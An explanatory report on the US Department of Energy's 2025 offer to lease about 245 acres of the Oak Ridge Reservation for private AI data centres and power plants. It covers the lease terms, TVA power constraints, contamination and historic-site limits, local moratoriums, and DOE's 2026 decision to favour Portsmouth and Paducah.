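# The US Department of Energy's 2025 plan for private AI data centres on the Oak Ridge Reservation

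## What DOE proposed for Oak Ridge and what became of it

In 2025 the US Department of Energy (DOE) invited private companies to lease federal land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and build AI data centres there at their own expense, along with power plants to help run them. Companies submitted proposals before the 1 December 2025 deadline. By August 2026 DOE was turning those proposals down, at least for now, and focusing on two other former uranium enrichment sites, at Portsmouth in Ohio and Paducah in Kentucky. Hellbender Press, a local environmental outlet, reported the change in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge — for now* (2026), citing a DOE spokesman in Oak Ridge who did not rule out data centres there later.

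### The land, and what a data centre needs from it

The Oak Ridge Reservation is the federal land around Oak Ridge, a city of about 34,000 people in greater Knoxville. The government took the land during the Second World War for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and DOE still holds most of it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), DOE's largest science and energy laboratory and the home of the Frontier supercomputer, occupies about 4,400 acres of the Reservation. It has more than 7,000 staff and an annual budget above $2 billion, according to *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), in which DOE set out its offer to companies.

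The East Tennessee Technology Park, also called Heritage Center, is an industrial park on the site of the wartime K-25 plant. K-25 enriched uranium in a mile-long building that was once the largest industrial building in the world. Demolition of the building ended in 2013. DOE's Office of Environmental Management has been cleaning up the site since 1996 and handing it over to industry piece by piece, so the remaining federal land there now has private neighbours. The land beside ORNL belongs to DOE's Office of Science, and the two offices issued the request for proposals together.

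An AI data centre is a building or campus of specialised processors that train AI models or run them for users. It needs level land, a large and constant supply of electricity, a way to remove heat (often with water) and a fibre-optic connection. Electricity is usually the hardest to find. NNSA (2026), DOE's nuclear weapons agency, announced a 1-gigawatt data centre planned for another DOE property, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. All data centres together use about 4.5% of US electricity today. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study projects 9.5% to 15% by 2030, according to Lyons-Burt (2026) in *How DOE Is Tackling the Data Center Power Crunch*.

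The electricity would have come from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region. At the technology park, the city distributes TVA's power and also provides water and sewers. Fibre already links ORNL, the nearby industrial parks and Knoxville. The clean-up rules for both pieces of land forbid any use of groundwater, so a tenant would have had to draw cooling water from the public supply or find another source.

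### From sixteen sites to four

DOE traces the plan to several executive orders that President Trump signed in 2025. Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 23 January, and order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy*, signed the same month, set out broad policy on AI and domestic energy. Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, is more directly relevant. It directs DOE, the Interior Department and the Department of War to authorise data centre construction on suitable federal land, but Trump did not sign it until 23 July, when DOE had been working on the idea for months. For Oak Ridge, DOE also cited order 14299, on advanced nuclear reactors for national security, which fits the interest in nuclear power throughout the offer.

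The public part of the process began on 3 April 2025, when DOE named 16 of its sites as candidates for AI data centres in *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025) and published a request for information (RFI). An RFI invites comments, and developers cannot win a lease by answering one. DOE asked how they would approach such projects, what technology they would use and whether the economics worked, with responses due by 7 May. *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* gives the end of 2025 as the target for starting construction and the end of 2027 as the target for starting operation.

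According to NNSA (2025), AI companies, data centre developers, energy developers and members of the public replied. On 24 July, the day after Trump signed order 14318, DOE cut the list to four sites: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah and Savannah River. Portsmouth, which DOE later put ahead of Oak Ridge, was not among them. DOE described the four as well placed for large data centres and new power generation, and said it could select partners by the end of the year (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). This was less ambitious than its goal in April, when it had hoped construction would start by then.

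Each site then issued its own solicitation. The law firm Perkins Coie lists Idaho's on 9 September, Oak Ridge's and Savannah River's on 30 September, and Paducah's on 31 October. Oak Ridge's came out sooner than Rob Seifert, who directs infrastructure policy for DOE's clean-up programme, had expected. Barber (2025) reported in *2 EM data center solicitations expected this fall* that Seifert had told a conference in September that it might appear in early November.

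DOE's press release, the change log in the Oak Ridge request and the corrected Hellbender Press article all date the request to 30 September 2025. The first version of that article, Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*, gave the date as 27 October, which cannot be right because DOE held its information day for bidders on 15 October.

### What was on offer

A request for proposals (RFP), unlike an RFI, invites bids. In this RFP, DOE offered two areas totalling about 245 acres.

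| | Site Area A | Site Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Immediately west of ORNL, where Bethel Valley Road meets Tennessee Highway 95 | East Tennessee Technology Park, on and around the K-25 site |
| Size | About 95 acres, in parcels of 73 and 22 acres | Up to 150 acres, of which about 83 have historic restrictions |
| Permitted use | Data centre only | Data centre, power generation or both |
| DOE office in charge | Office of Science | Office of Environmental Management |

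In April DOE had only asked for comments, through an RFI whose appendices gave the location and available acreage of each of the 16 sites. Now it was offering particular tracts at Oak Ridge and setting rules for what a tenant could build on each.

The technology park supplied 150 of the 245 acres, but about 83 of those lie in the historic K-25 footprint. The K-25 building site has been part of the Manhattan Project National Historical Park since 2015, and the law that created the park and a 2012 preservation agreement limit the site to commemoration and interpretation. DOE told bidders that the parties to the agreement could amend it, but that they should presume anything built there would have to convey the scale of the former plant, in a design acceptable to those parties. Five weeks earlier, a platform had opened to give visitors a view over the empty footprint. Without a deal on the historic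 land, a developer could count on about 162 acres across both areas, compared with the up to 700 acres DOE was offering at Paducah.

DOE required every proposal to include new power generation, or at least a plan to work with someone building it in the region. A company could open a first phase on TVA power and add its own plant as the campus grew. Some of the generation could be off the leased land. A bidder could put a data centre beside ORNL and a power plant at the technology park, put both at the technology park, or propose only a power plant there. DOE said it was particularly open to nuclear and geothermal technologies. On 14 October, two weeks after publication, it clarified the passages on who could bid and which combinations they could propose.

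The next day, DOE held the industry day. In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), it had promised applicants an explanation of the process and a tour of the sites. The event was virtual, and DOE has a video online that shows aerial footage of both tracts and promotes Oak Ridge's nuclear infrastructure and expertise. Hellbender Press reports that multiple companies from different industries attended, but does not name them. That mix would fit an offer that needed both a data centre operator and someone able to build a power plant, but there is no public list of attendees to confirm this.

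Proposals for Oak Ridge were due on 1 December, too late for DOE to meet its April target of starting construction there by the end of 2025. DOE still had to compare the bids, negotiate a lease and complete its environmental review before construction could start. Three days after the deadline, Holly Akers, an environmental specialist at DOE, said in *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors* (Akers, 2025) that DOE planned to notify the winners in the first or second quarter of 2026. That means by the end of March if she meant federal fiscal quarters, or by the end of June if she meant calendar quarters.

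### The pause and the refusal

DOE had officially paused the process by late January 2026. The federal contract notice for Oak Ridge, in a copy dated 26 January (BidPulsar, *Request for Proposals*, 2026), includes a statement that DOE had "temporarily paused" all its current AI and energy land solicitations "pending a department review". The notice includes no reason for the review, no end date and no information about what would happen to bids already received. DOE does not appear to have published a fuller account.

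The pause nominally covered every site, but it is hard to tell how much it stopped in practice. *RFP for Savannah River data centers closed, proposals being assessed* (Salem, 2026) reported on 30 January that the Savannah River field manager had told a conference that the assessment of proposals was under way. DOE may have put off decisions while its staff kept reviewing proposals. Whatever the review concluded, the department was choosing partners again by the summer. On 20 July it picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, and on 29 July it announced a partnership at Paducah (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

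DOE made no such announcement for Oak Ridge. On 26 August, Ben Williams, communications director for DOE's environmental management office in Oak Ridge, was quoted in Hellbender Press as saying that DOE had received proposals before the deadline but was turning them down for now. It would instead concentrate its resources on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason. The article does not give the number of proposals or name the bidders, so outsiders cannot tell whether DOE passed over good bids or received little worth taking.

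The refusal may have resulted from the January review, but Williams did not connect the two. He speaks for only one of the two offices behind the RFP, the one in charge of the technology park, but his statement covers both areas and refers to the whole department: "The Department has not yet decided on future missions for Oak Ridge". He added that this left open whether those missions would include large data centres. He still counted Oak Ridge, along with Portsmouth and Paducah, as well suited to AI, nuclear work or power generation.

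### What DOE plans for the land now

For now, DOE's plans at Oak Ridge are mostly nuclear. Three weeks before Williams's statement became public, DOE promoted the area as the "Oak Ridge American Energy Hub" in *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026). The name refers mainly to the former federal land that DOE has been transferring to the community for years, rather than to a single project. DOE has transferred more than 2,500 acres so far and expects to transfer hundreds more in the near term. Businesses there have announced about $10 billion of projected investment.

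The companies DOE lists work on most stages of the nuclear fuel cycle. Orano USA plans a uranium enrichment plant, LIS Technologies is developing laser enrichment, and TRISO-X makes fuel for new kinds of reactor, including those that Kairos Power is building locally. Radiant Nuclear has announced a factory for very small reactors, and Oklo has announced a plant to recycle used fuel. TVA is pursuing a small modular reactor at its nearby Clinch River site and cites data centres in its forecasts of electricity demand. Oak Ridge may therefore end up supplying power and fuel for AI data centres built elsewhere.

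This leaves open what happens to the 245 acres in the RFP. DOE had reserved the right to accept proposals for all, some or none of the tracts, and afterwards to hold a new competition or use the land in some other way. Hellbender Press left Williams's account unchanged when it corrected and expanded its article in early September. On 9 October Lyons-Burt still described DOE as leasing four federal sites for AI campuses, including Oak Ridge, and counted named partners at two, but for Oak Ridge that description was six weeks out of date.

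## The case for Oak Ridge and the objections to it

### What DOE hoped to gain

DOE told bidders that the country needed more computing capacity and electricity to stay ahead of other countries in AI, protect its security and advance science. It also counted power generation as part of military preparedness. Leasing federal land would add computing capacity and power at private expense. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), DOE chose Oak Ridge, Savannah River and Idaho because each could host data centres and power plants together, which would also make the grid more reliable.

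Hellbender Press quotes Joel Bradburne, then acting head of DOE's clean-up programme, as saying that Oak Ridge, one of the original Manhattan Project sites, was ready for a role in "Manhattan Project 2.0". The comparison fits the site better than it fits the plan. The government paid for K-25 in the 1940s and kept what the plant made, whereas in 2025 DOE wanted private owners who would serve the commercial market, and it did not commit to buying any computing from them. Apart from whatever ORNL gained from having the data centres nearby, the benefit to national security would have been indirect.

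DOE also argued that data centres could lower electricity bills, even though they use a lot of power. It explained this most clearly in its July 2026 announcement for Paducah, where it said the developers would build more generation and storage than the campus needs and sell the surplus to the regional grid. The Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge similarly aims to make data centre companies cover the full cost of the energy and equipment they require. DOE asked for less at Oak Ridge, where it encouraged bidders to limit their effect on local electricity costs but did not require the new generation it wanted from them to produce a surplus.

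These aims could justify a data centre on any suitable federal land. The case for Oak Ridge in particular was that a company could build there quickly, get power, use the land without much trouble and count on local support.

### Would federal land have been faster?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of a major action before they decide on it, and this includes DOE's decision to sign a lease. Developers on private land can often avoid NEPA altogether, so the review time is a disadvantage of using federal land, and DOE had to save time elsewhere to make up for it.

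How long a review takes depends mostly on its level. Some kinds of action qualify for a categorical exclusion because an agency has already found that they don't normally have significant effects. Otherwise the agency usually writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study. The review ends there if the agency makes a finding of no significant impact, but if the effects look significant, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, which takes much longer.

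DOE had already done some environmental review for Site Area B, at the technology park. An assessment it completed in October 2011 for transferring land there found no significant impact from a range of industrial uses. DOE told bidders that it would check whether each project fitted within those uses or a categorical exclusion, and do more work if it did not. A warehouse-like building probably would fit. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts and has its own power plant is harder to reconcile with a 2011 study, and DOE did not promise that the old finding would be enough. It cited no comparable assessment for Site Area A, beside ORNL.

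DOE offered some ways to save time. A bidder could prepare the environmental documents itself, or pay a contractor that DOE chose and directed. DOE could also sign a conditional lease before the environmental review ended, so that the tenant could work on designs and permit applications. The tenant could not normally start construction until the review was complete, and if DOE then decided against the project, the lease would end. Construction at Site Area A also needed approval from DOE, the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency and Tennessee's environment department. Some work at the technology park also needed the Interior Department's approval.

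DOE's schedule left little slack. In the RFP, it expected a data centre to take six to 18 months to develop and one to two years to build, or 18 to 42 months in total. If DOE had chosen a tenant in April 2026, roughly when it had said it would notify winners, the data centre would have opened between October 2027 and October 2029. DOE's target for starting operation was the end of 2027, so only a project near the fast end of both ranges would have met it.

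New generation could have taken even longer, especially if it was nuclear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 14 months to review TVA's application to build a reactor at nearby Clinch River, which it said was four months ahead of schedule. TVA had held an early site permit since 2019, so the site's suitability for a reactor was already settled. DOE allowed bidders to seek its own authorisation instead of an NRC licence, and to open a first phase on grid power. Starting on grid power was probably the only realistic way to pair a reactor with a data centre opening before 2030.

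The Paducah developers expect to finish construction in 2031, more than five years after DOE began seeking offers. Parts of that campus may open earlier, and it is far larger than anything Oak Ridge could have held, but its schedule gives little support to the idea that using DOE land would let data centres open by 2027. Federal land may still save time compared with a private site that faces a long zoning fight.

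### Power nearby, but none reserved

In its April 2025 request for information, DOE pointed to 500-kilovolt transmission lines, natural gas and a planned small reactor project of up to 800 megawatts at Clinch River, about five miles away. In its request for proposals, it described TVA's electricity as abundant, cheap and reliable, but did not promise a tenant any of it. The lease covered only land, and a tenant at the technology park would have had to work out the available capacity with TVA and the city.

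TVA has a duty to supply the local power companies it serves. After TVA approved power for xAI's data centre in Memphis, Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive at the time, said "Our answer will always be yes", but added that TVA could decide when and on what conditions, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). xAI had to be able to cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. In February 2026 the TVA board authorised up to 150 megawatts more for the company, as WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants* reports. So a large AI customer can get power from TVA, though it may have to take it in stages and accept interruptions.

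TVA's terms have since become stricter. On 20 August 2026, six days before Hellbender Press reported that DOE was turning down the Oak Ridge proposals, TVA's board created a separate rate for data centres. Nashville Scene reports that the rate will average about 10% more than they pay now, with an extra capacity charge for those using more than 5 megawatts. The board also changed its policy so that TVA connects new loads above 100 megawatts according to its available capacity and priorities. An AI campus at Oak Ridge would almost certainly have exceeded 100 megawatts.

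There is also a queue for grid connections. Data centres made up 18% of TVA's industrial load in 2025, according to Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026). ThinkTennessee, a nonpartisan think tank, found that pending connection requests were five times the existing demand from data centres, Nashville Scene reports. Many of those projects may never be built, since developers often ask for power in several places before they build in one, but TVA still has to plan for them. TVA (2026) expects to need between 11 and 32 gigawatts of additional generating capacity by 2040, and has 4.1 gigawatts under construction.

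That range is wide enough to lend some support to an argument from the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, a Knoxville-based environmental group. The group says that demand forecasts for data centres are too speculative, and that TVA is using them to justify fossil fuel plants whose costs and pollution will fall on the public. TVA's new rate addresses part of the complaint by charging data centres more of the cost of serving them, but it does not address the pollution. At the February meeting, the board also voted to keep two major coal plants running.

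The NRC approved TVA's construction permit for the reactor in late September 2026, but the permit covers a single 300-megawatt unit, well under half of the maximum that DOE had advertised. TVA has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating with industry partners over how to share the cost, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). The NRC noted in *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026) that TVA will also need a separate operating licence before it can load fuel. TVA wants the plant to help meet growing demand across the region, and DOE had no share of its output to offer a tenant.

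DOE's best reply to these objections was its requirement that bidders plan for new generation. It also encouraged data centres that could reduce their demand in an emergency, much as xAI had agreed to do. Those measures make sense as a long-term answer, but a first phase on grid power would still have needed TVA's consent. The new generation might have resembled what is planned at Paducah. DOE described a three-phase development there with advanced nuclear power in a presentation published by the National Academies, but the partners it selected plan 2 gigawatts of natural gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. DOE has not published the Oak Ridge proposals, so it is impossible to check whether those bidders also preferred gas.

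### The condition of the land

In its request for information, DOE reported no significant environmental restrictions at the ORNL site. By September it was telling bidders that CERCLA, the federal law on cleaning up contaminated sites, ruled out housing and groundwater use there.

The two descriptions are less contradictory than they look, because a data centre campus would not include houses and a developer could use public water. But the change matters for cooling, and it shows that the first description was not good enough to plan from. DOE asked bidders to show that their projects could handle any limits on water and remain viable in a drought. It also leased the land as is, leaving each bidder to investigate the ground.

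CERCLA rules at the technology park also require tenants to get DOE's approval before excavating, and new buildings to have passive protection against vapours that can rise from contaminated soil or groundwater. DOE has a team to help companies meet these requirements, and the companies already at the park show that industry can operate under them. A data centre would still need a lot of excavation for its foundations, buried cables and cooling pipes.

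The K-25 footprint was the bigger obstacle, because the parties to the 2012 preservation agreement had to consent to any building there. The agreement was a compromise in which DOE, having failed to save any of the decayed plant, undertook to preserve the slab and build a viewing tower and a replica section to hold original equipment. The tower and replica proved too expensive, so visitors got a viewing platform instead. DOE now suggested that a data centre or power plant might be built as a replica of the old buildings, with the same orientation.

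A mile-long data centre on the outline of K-25 would show the plant's size better than an empty field does, and a private company would pay for it. DOE also saw a link between the site's wartime purpose and a new project of national importance. Hellbender Press disagreed, asking only weeks after the platform had opened whether data centre construction was "already trumping our national history". Even with the signatories' consent, a project had to fit the purposes of the law that created the park, so a company in a hurry could not safely include these 83 acres in its schedule.

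### The larger sites DOE preferred

Paducah, the smallest of the other three sites on DOE's 2025 list, had about four times as much land to offer as Oak Ridge without the K-25 footprint. DOE listed 3,103 acres at Savannah River and about 44,000 at Idaho National Laboratory. Some of the listed land may be hard to build on, but the difference in acreage is too large for that to matter much.

The projects that went ahead are correspondingly large. At Paducah, Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy will build the power infrastructure. DOE puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. At Portsmouth, DOE is working with SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio on 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to DOE's *Powering America’s AI Future*. Mitchell (2026) reports in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike* that the chipmaker Nvidia has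 joined SB Energy to secure an initial 4.25 gigawatts there, with OpenAI as the tenant.

If the Paducah campus uses all 700 acres, it will have about 2.6 megawatts per acre. At that density, the 162 acres at Oak Ridge outside the K-25 footprint would support about 420 megawatts, and the full 245 acres about 630. These rough estimates could be too low, since Paducah may not need all its land, or too high if a power plant took up part of the Oak Ridge site. At 420 to 630 megawatts, the data centre would have been substantial, but only about a tenth to a seventh the size of the first part of Portsmouth.

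DOE may have dropped Oak Ridge because it was too small, but this is an inference, since DOE gave no reason beyond where it is putting its resources. The same DOE clean-up office is responsible for Portsmouth, Paducah and the technology park. If its staff could finish only two sets of negotiations, it would be natural to choose the two that promised several gigawatts.

Size may not have been the only difference. Portsmouth and Paducah both had power companies committed to building generation, and Paducah also had strong political backing. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, said that state and local officials strongly supported the investment and that he had personally pressed the energy secretary for it. The Oak Ridge bidders may have lacked similar support, or may have had good partners and still lost.

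### Local support for nuclear work and opposition to data centres

Oak Ridge has hosted nuclear work for more than 80 years, and its public institutions still want more of it. The Department of Energy lists the city, Anderson County, Roane County and several local development bodies as partners in bringing nuclear companies to former federal land. Tennessee has put $95 million into a fund for nuclear businesses, training and sites since 2023. But residents who accept uranium enrichment nearby may not accept data centres.

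In June 2026, Anderson County's commissioners voted unanimously for a two-year moratorium on data centres, cryptocurrency mines and large battery facilities. The hearing drew a standing-room-only crowd to the courthouse, according to The Courier News' *No data centers, crypto, batteries for two years* (2026). Residents and commissioners worried about noise, water, power and emergency response. Commissioner Sabra Beauchamp asked how the grid would support data centres when people had already faced rolling blackouts while cooking Christmas dinner.

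Anderson County (2026) explained before the hearing that its zoning rules dated from 1977 and did not mention data centres. Its planning commission had drafted milder amendments that would have allowed data centres in industrial zones after a special approval process, but the county commissioners chose to wait and take expert advice. The county's law director and mayor did not think it could ban data centres permanently, and no applications were pending. The vote is therefore best read as a demand for time and better rules.

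Other local governments adopted similar moratoriums. Roane County's also lasts two years, Hellbender Press reports. The city of Clinton approved a six-month moratorium, also unanimously, according to The Courier News' *Clinton approves six-month hold on data centers* (2026). Knoxville's council approved a one-year moratorium at the mayor's request, with no proposals pending there either, according to the City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium*. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy wants an 18-month national pause so that governments can write rules on transparency, pollution, cost and risk before construction starts.

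None of the local moratoriums would have stopped a data centre on DOE's land. Both tracts are inside the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning and zoning rules, so the county measures do not apply there. But DOE allowed bidders to put part of a project off the leased land, and a large battery in an unincorporated part of Anderson County would have fallen under the county's moratorium.

The city's zoning would not have applied to Site Area A either, because federal property is exempt from local zoning. DOE said only that it would coordinate new development with local governments. It expected tenants at the technology park, which has private neighbours, to keep in line with the city's industrial zoning.

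Critics can therefore argue that choosing federal land gets round local opposition. ThinkTennessee recommends that local governments use zoning and special permits to decide where data centres belong. Those tools would have had little force beside ORNL, even if nearby residents bore the noise and the strain on utilities. Supporters of the federal programme can answer that AI capacity is a national need, and that a town should not be able to block it on land the whole country owns. That argument is stronger for a government laboratory than for a commercial data centre that could be built elsewhere.

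Oak Ridge would have had some influence over the project even with the exemption. NEPA would still have required DOE to consider the project's environmental effects, and DOE asked bidders to gauge local sentiment and plan for the risk of opposition. At the technology park, the city also controls the water, sewers and electricity distribution, which a developer would have needed more than a zoning permit.

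## What the lease offered and what it demanded

A company that won a site at Oak Ridge would have received the use of some federal land for a few decades, and little else. Legally, the offer was a ground lease, a long rental of land on which the tenant builds at its own expense. The Department of Energy (DOE) called it "more than a ground lease" in its announcement and spoke of a partnership with a national laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets DOE lease land in this way to companies and other non-federal bodies.

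The Department of Energy (DOE) offered bidders a lease, with no grant or procurement contract. It told them that the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, did not apply because DOE was leasing out land rather than buying anything. DOE took on no duty to buy computing or electricity later, and it required every project to be viable without federal money, apart from a possible loan. It also ruled out transferring the land by deed, according to summaries of its answers to bidders on Sweetspot, a website that lists federal contract notices, though one summary mentions an exception for the acreage around the K-25 footprint.

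Bidders paid for their own proposals and agreed to protect the government against any claims arising from the process. DOE could reject every proposal, so the companies it turned down in August 2026 had little recourse.

### What the tenant would have paid for

DOE offered the land as is, so the tenant would have had to clear, level and fence it. DOE disclosed wetlands on the smaller parcel beside ORNL. Part of the land at the technology park lies in a floodplain, and DOE had only limited information about how well the ground there could support buildings.

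The tenant also had to pay for every utility connection, including any upgrade to DOE's existing infrastructure. High-voltage lines cross Site Area A, but the company would have had to negotiate its own interconnection, the agreement and equipment that join a large power user to the grid. It could not connect to DOE's electrical equipment without written permission. According to Sweetspot, the bid documents included a questionnaire about the company's ten-year forecast of electricity demand and whether it could interrupt its load or run outside TVA's peak hours.

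In the RFP, DOE made the tenant responsible for any property taxes and for any charges in place of them. In the spring of 2025, Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* had listed freedom from property tax among the possible savings of using federal land. Bidders also had to propose a rent for each stage of the project and justify it with market data.

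The draft lease for Site Area A would have required the tenant to accept all liability for injuries and property damage connected with its use of the land, and to carry property, liability and construction insurance.

When the lease ended, DOE could keep any of the buildings without paying for them. The tenant had to demolish the rest and return the land to its original condition. Restoration meant surveying the plants, wildlife, soil and water before construction, then monitoring the recovery afterwards, which DOE said typically takes more than five years.

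DOE also wanted a decommissioning bond, which guarantees money for the demolition even if the tenant goes bankrupt. For Site Area A, DOE did not make clear when the bond was due. One clause points to five years before the end of the lease and another to the start of construction. On a 30-year lease, the earlier date would have required the tenant to pay for the bond for more than 20 additional years.

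### How long the data centre could have run

In the RFP, DOE asked for at least ten years of operation but did not state the lease's total length. The only figure, 20 to 30 years with options to renew, comes from Sweetspot's summaries of the answers to bidders.

At Site Area A, DOE required decommissioning no later than 24 months before the lease ended. If a 30-year lease started when the company began development, and the data centre opened 3.5 years later, as on DOE's slowest timetable, it could operate for at most 24.5 years. A 20-year lease would allow at most 14.5. If DOE meant that the tenant had to finish the demolition by the 24-month deadline, rather than start it, the data centre would have to close even earlier.

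The rule for the technology park was more lenient, giving the tenant 24 months after the lease ended to clear the site. Idaho's tenants would also have cleared their sites after their leases ended, over a period negotiated with DOE, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). DOE did not explain why it set a stricter rule for the land beside ORNL.

A 24.5-year lease is long enough for a data centre to replace its processors several times. It would have suited a reactor at the technology park less well, since the NRC can license one for 40 years. The reactor's owner would have had to renew the lease, or charge enough for electricity to recover the plant's cost before the lease ended.

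### DOE's control over the tenant

A data centre developer often rents capacity to an AI company and borrows against the income. At Oak Ridge, the developer would have needed DOE's approval for both. DOE could refuse a sublease or a transfer for "any justifiable reason", and the developer could not pledge the lease or the project's cash flow to a lender without DOE's consent. DOE told bidders that it would also allow mergers and acquisitions with its consent.

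In the RFP, DOE reserved a right to end the lease on grounds that the lease would specify. In the draft lease for Site Area A, these included a national emergency and a change in ORNL's mission, according to Sweetspot. The possibility of a change in mission would have worried any lender, because a company could have spent billions of dollars and then lost the site through a decision about the neighbouring laboratory. DOE also listed a possible clause requiring the tenant to make reasonable changes to its activities to accommodate new DOE facilities. Bidders could have tried to negotiate narrower terms, but DOE could end negotiations whenever it thought they were going badly.

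### What DOE looked for in a bid

DOE's requirement for new generation was fairly loose. If a bidder proposed to build a data centre and its power supply at once, the supply had to be ready when the data centre opened. A bidder with a phased project had to explain how it would power the first phase. But DOE set no minimum amount of generation, and a bidder could rely on another company's new power project in the region.

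DOE ranked the bids on five factors:

| Importance | Factor | What DOE would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Return to the government | Rent and anything else of value offered for the land |
| Highest | Financial capability | Funding, financial strength and ability to pay for decommissioning |
| Middle | Organisation and experience | The team and its record on similar projects |
| Lowest | Project description | The technology, layout and land requested |
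| Lowest | Project plan | Schedule, power, water, security, community effects and other practical matters |

The two highest-ranked factors counted for more than the other three combined. This makes sense for a landlord, whose worst outcome is a half-built campus and a bankrupt tenant. It fits less well with DOE's stated aim of adding AI capacity quickly, because the construction schedule fell under one of the two lowest-ranked factors. Most of the things that worried people in Anderson County also fell under the two lowest-ranked factors. DOE could still reject a bid that carried an unacceptable risk on any factor. It could also favour projects that used American suppliers, supported ORNL's work or helped to spread the chosen projects geographically.

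DOE hoped to complete negotiations by 1 March 2026, 90 days after the deadline for proposals. It paused the process in January.

### Federal loans and cheap land

DOE would not give the tenant money, but it might lend some through its Loan Programs Office, which finances energy and manufacturing projects that typically cost $1 billion or more. The office can lend up to 80% of a project's eligible costs for up to 30 years.

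A project can qualify for these loans, for example, by using innovative technology, replacing energy infrastructure that has shut down or making the grid more reliable. DOE's examples included nuclear reactors and energy infrastructure for data centres. The loans suited the power plants better than the data centres.

A bidder that leased the land at a discount could have become ineligible for a DOE loan guarantee. Under a rule called "denial of double benefit", DOE cannot guarantee a loan for a project that expects to benefit from certain other federal support, including the use of federal property. The rule is meant to stop borrowers from repaying federal loans with other federal money. Congress made an exception for projects on leased federal land, but only if the tenant pays the full market rent, entirely in cash, and the money goes to the Treasury.

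Paying part of the rent in kind could also have put a company's loan at risk. Yet the Department of Energy (DOE) had invited bidders to offer things other than cash in return for the land, such as shared infrastructure or computing for its researchers, where the law allowed. A company might have avoided the problem by making the data centre and the power plant separate projects, with the data centre paying partly in computing and the power plant paying cash, since support for a fully separate project may not trigger the rule. DOE would have decided this case by case.

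### Who could bid

Bidders had to be organised under US law, have a place of business in the country, and be under majority domestic ownership and control. Foreign investors could therefore hold a minority share, subject to a review for undue foreign influence. DOE barred "entities of concern", a legal category that includes companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List and on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

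The review would have continued for the life of the lease. The company would have had 15 business days to report any change that made its disclosures inaccurate. Other possible clauses required advance notice of new directors, of loans or investors from a "foreign country of concern", and of internet-connected equipment made in such a country. DOE could demand that a participant be removed or end the lease, and the company could not appeal against a review's findings. DOE also told bidders that they could choose which customers to take as future tenants, except for foreign entities.

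### How the terms looked to developers

Before DOE paused the offer, the law firm Perkins Coie warned in *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* that lease negotiations with the government would be complex, and left open whether developers would find the terms commercially acceptable. The firm considered Oak Ridge well suited to technology partnerships, but expected complications from the laboratory's scientific work and safety rules. It saw grid connections and access to transmission as the biggest risks for new power plants at all four sites, and thought Paducah had an advantage in this respect.

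Small companies would have struggled to meet these demands alone. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* describes the similar Idaho offer as designed for well-capitalised developers who could bring data centre operators, energy providers and infrastructure partners together. DOE also suggested that consortia might be better placed than single companies at Oak Ridge.

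The bidders have not published their views. DOE's answers to them covered subjects including mergers, renewals and ownership of the buildings, which suggests that they wanted to know how secure their investment would be. According to Sweetspot, DOE's list of industry day attendees includes representatives of AMD, Intel, Oracle and NextEra Energy. Attending does not show that a company submitted a bid or liked the terms. NextEra later joined the project at Paducah.

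### No conditions on the AI models

DOE asked much more about who would own the data centre than about the AI models inside it. Bidders had to say who would use the data centre and for how long, mainly to show that it would have enough customers. They also had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. But DOE did not require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities, and it set no specific rules for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy a model.

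The closest DOE came to such a condition was a general ban on activities that endangered the health and safety of the community, the government or the workforce. DOE could also require more security measures after a review. These terms might have covered a badly protected model, but DOE did not write them with models in mind. Sweetspot's summary of the draft lease mentions no condition on models either, though a short summary could have left one out.

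President Biden had wanted much more from companies on federal land. He signed executive order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed DOE and the Defense Department to seek tenants for data centres that could develop models at or beyond the state of the art. The departments had to put a list of conditions in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the national interest allowed.

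| Subject | Biden's order | DOE's offer at Oak Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | New generation of any kind, or a plan to work with a new power project |
| Cost | Developer pays all costs and a fair market rent | Developer pays all costs and proposes a rent |
| Security | Federal standards covering the site and model weights | A plan from the bidder, for DOE to refine |
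| Model evaluation | Agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute on research and risk evaluations | No condition |
| Government access to models | Access for national security uses, at market rates or better | No condition |
| Small companies | A plan to offer them spare computing | No condition |
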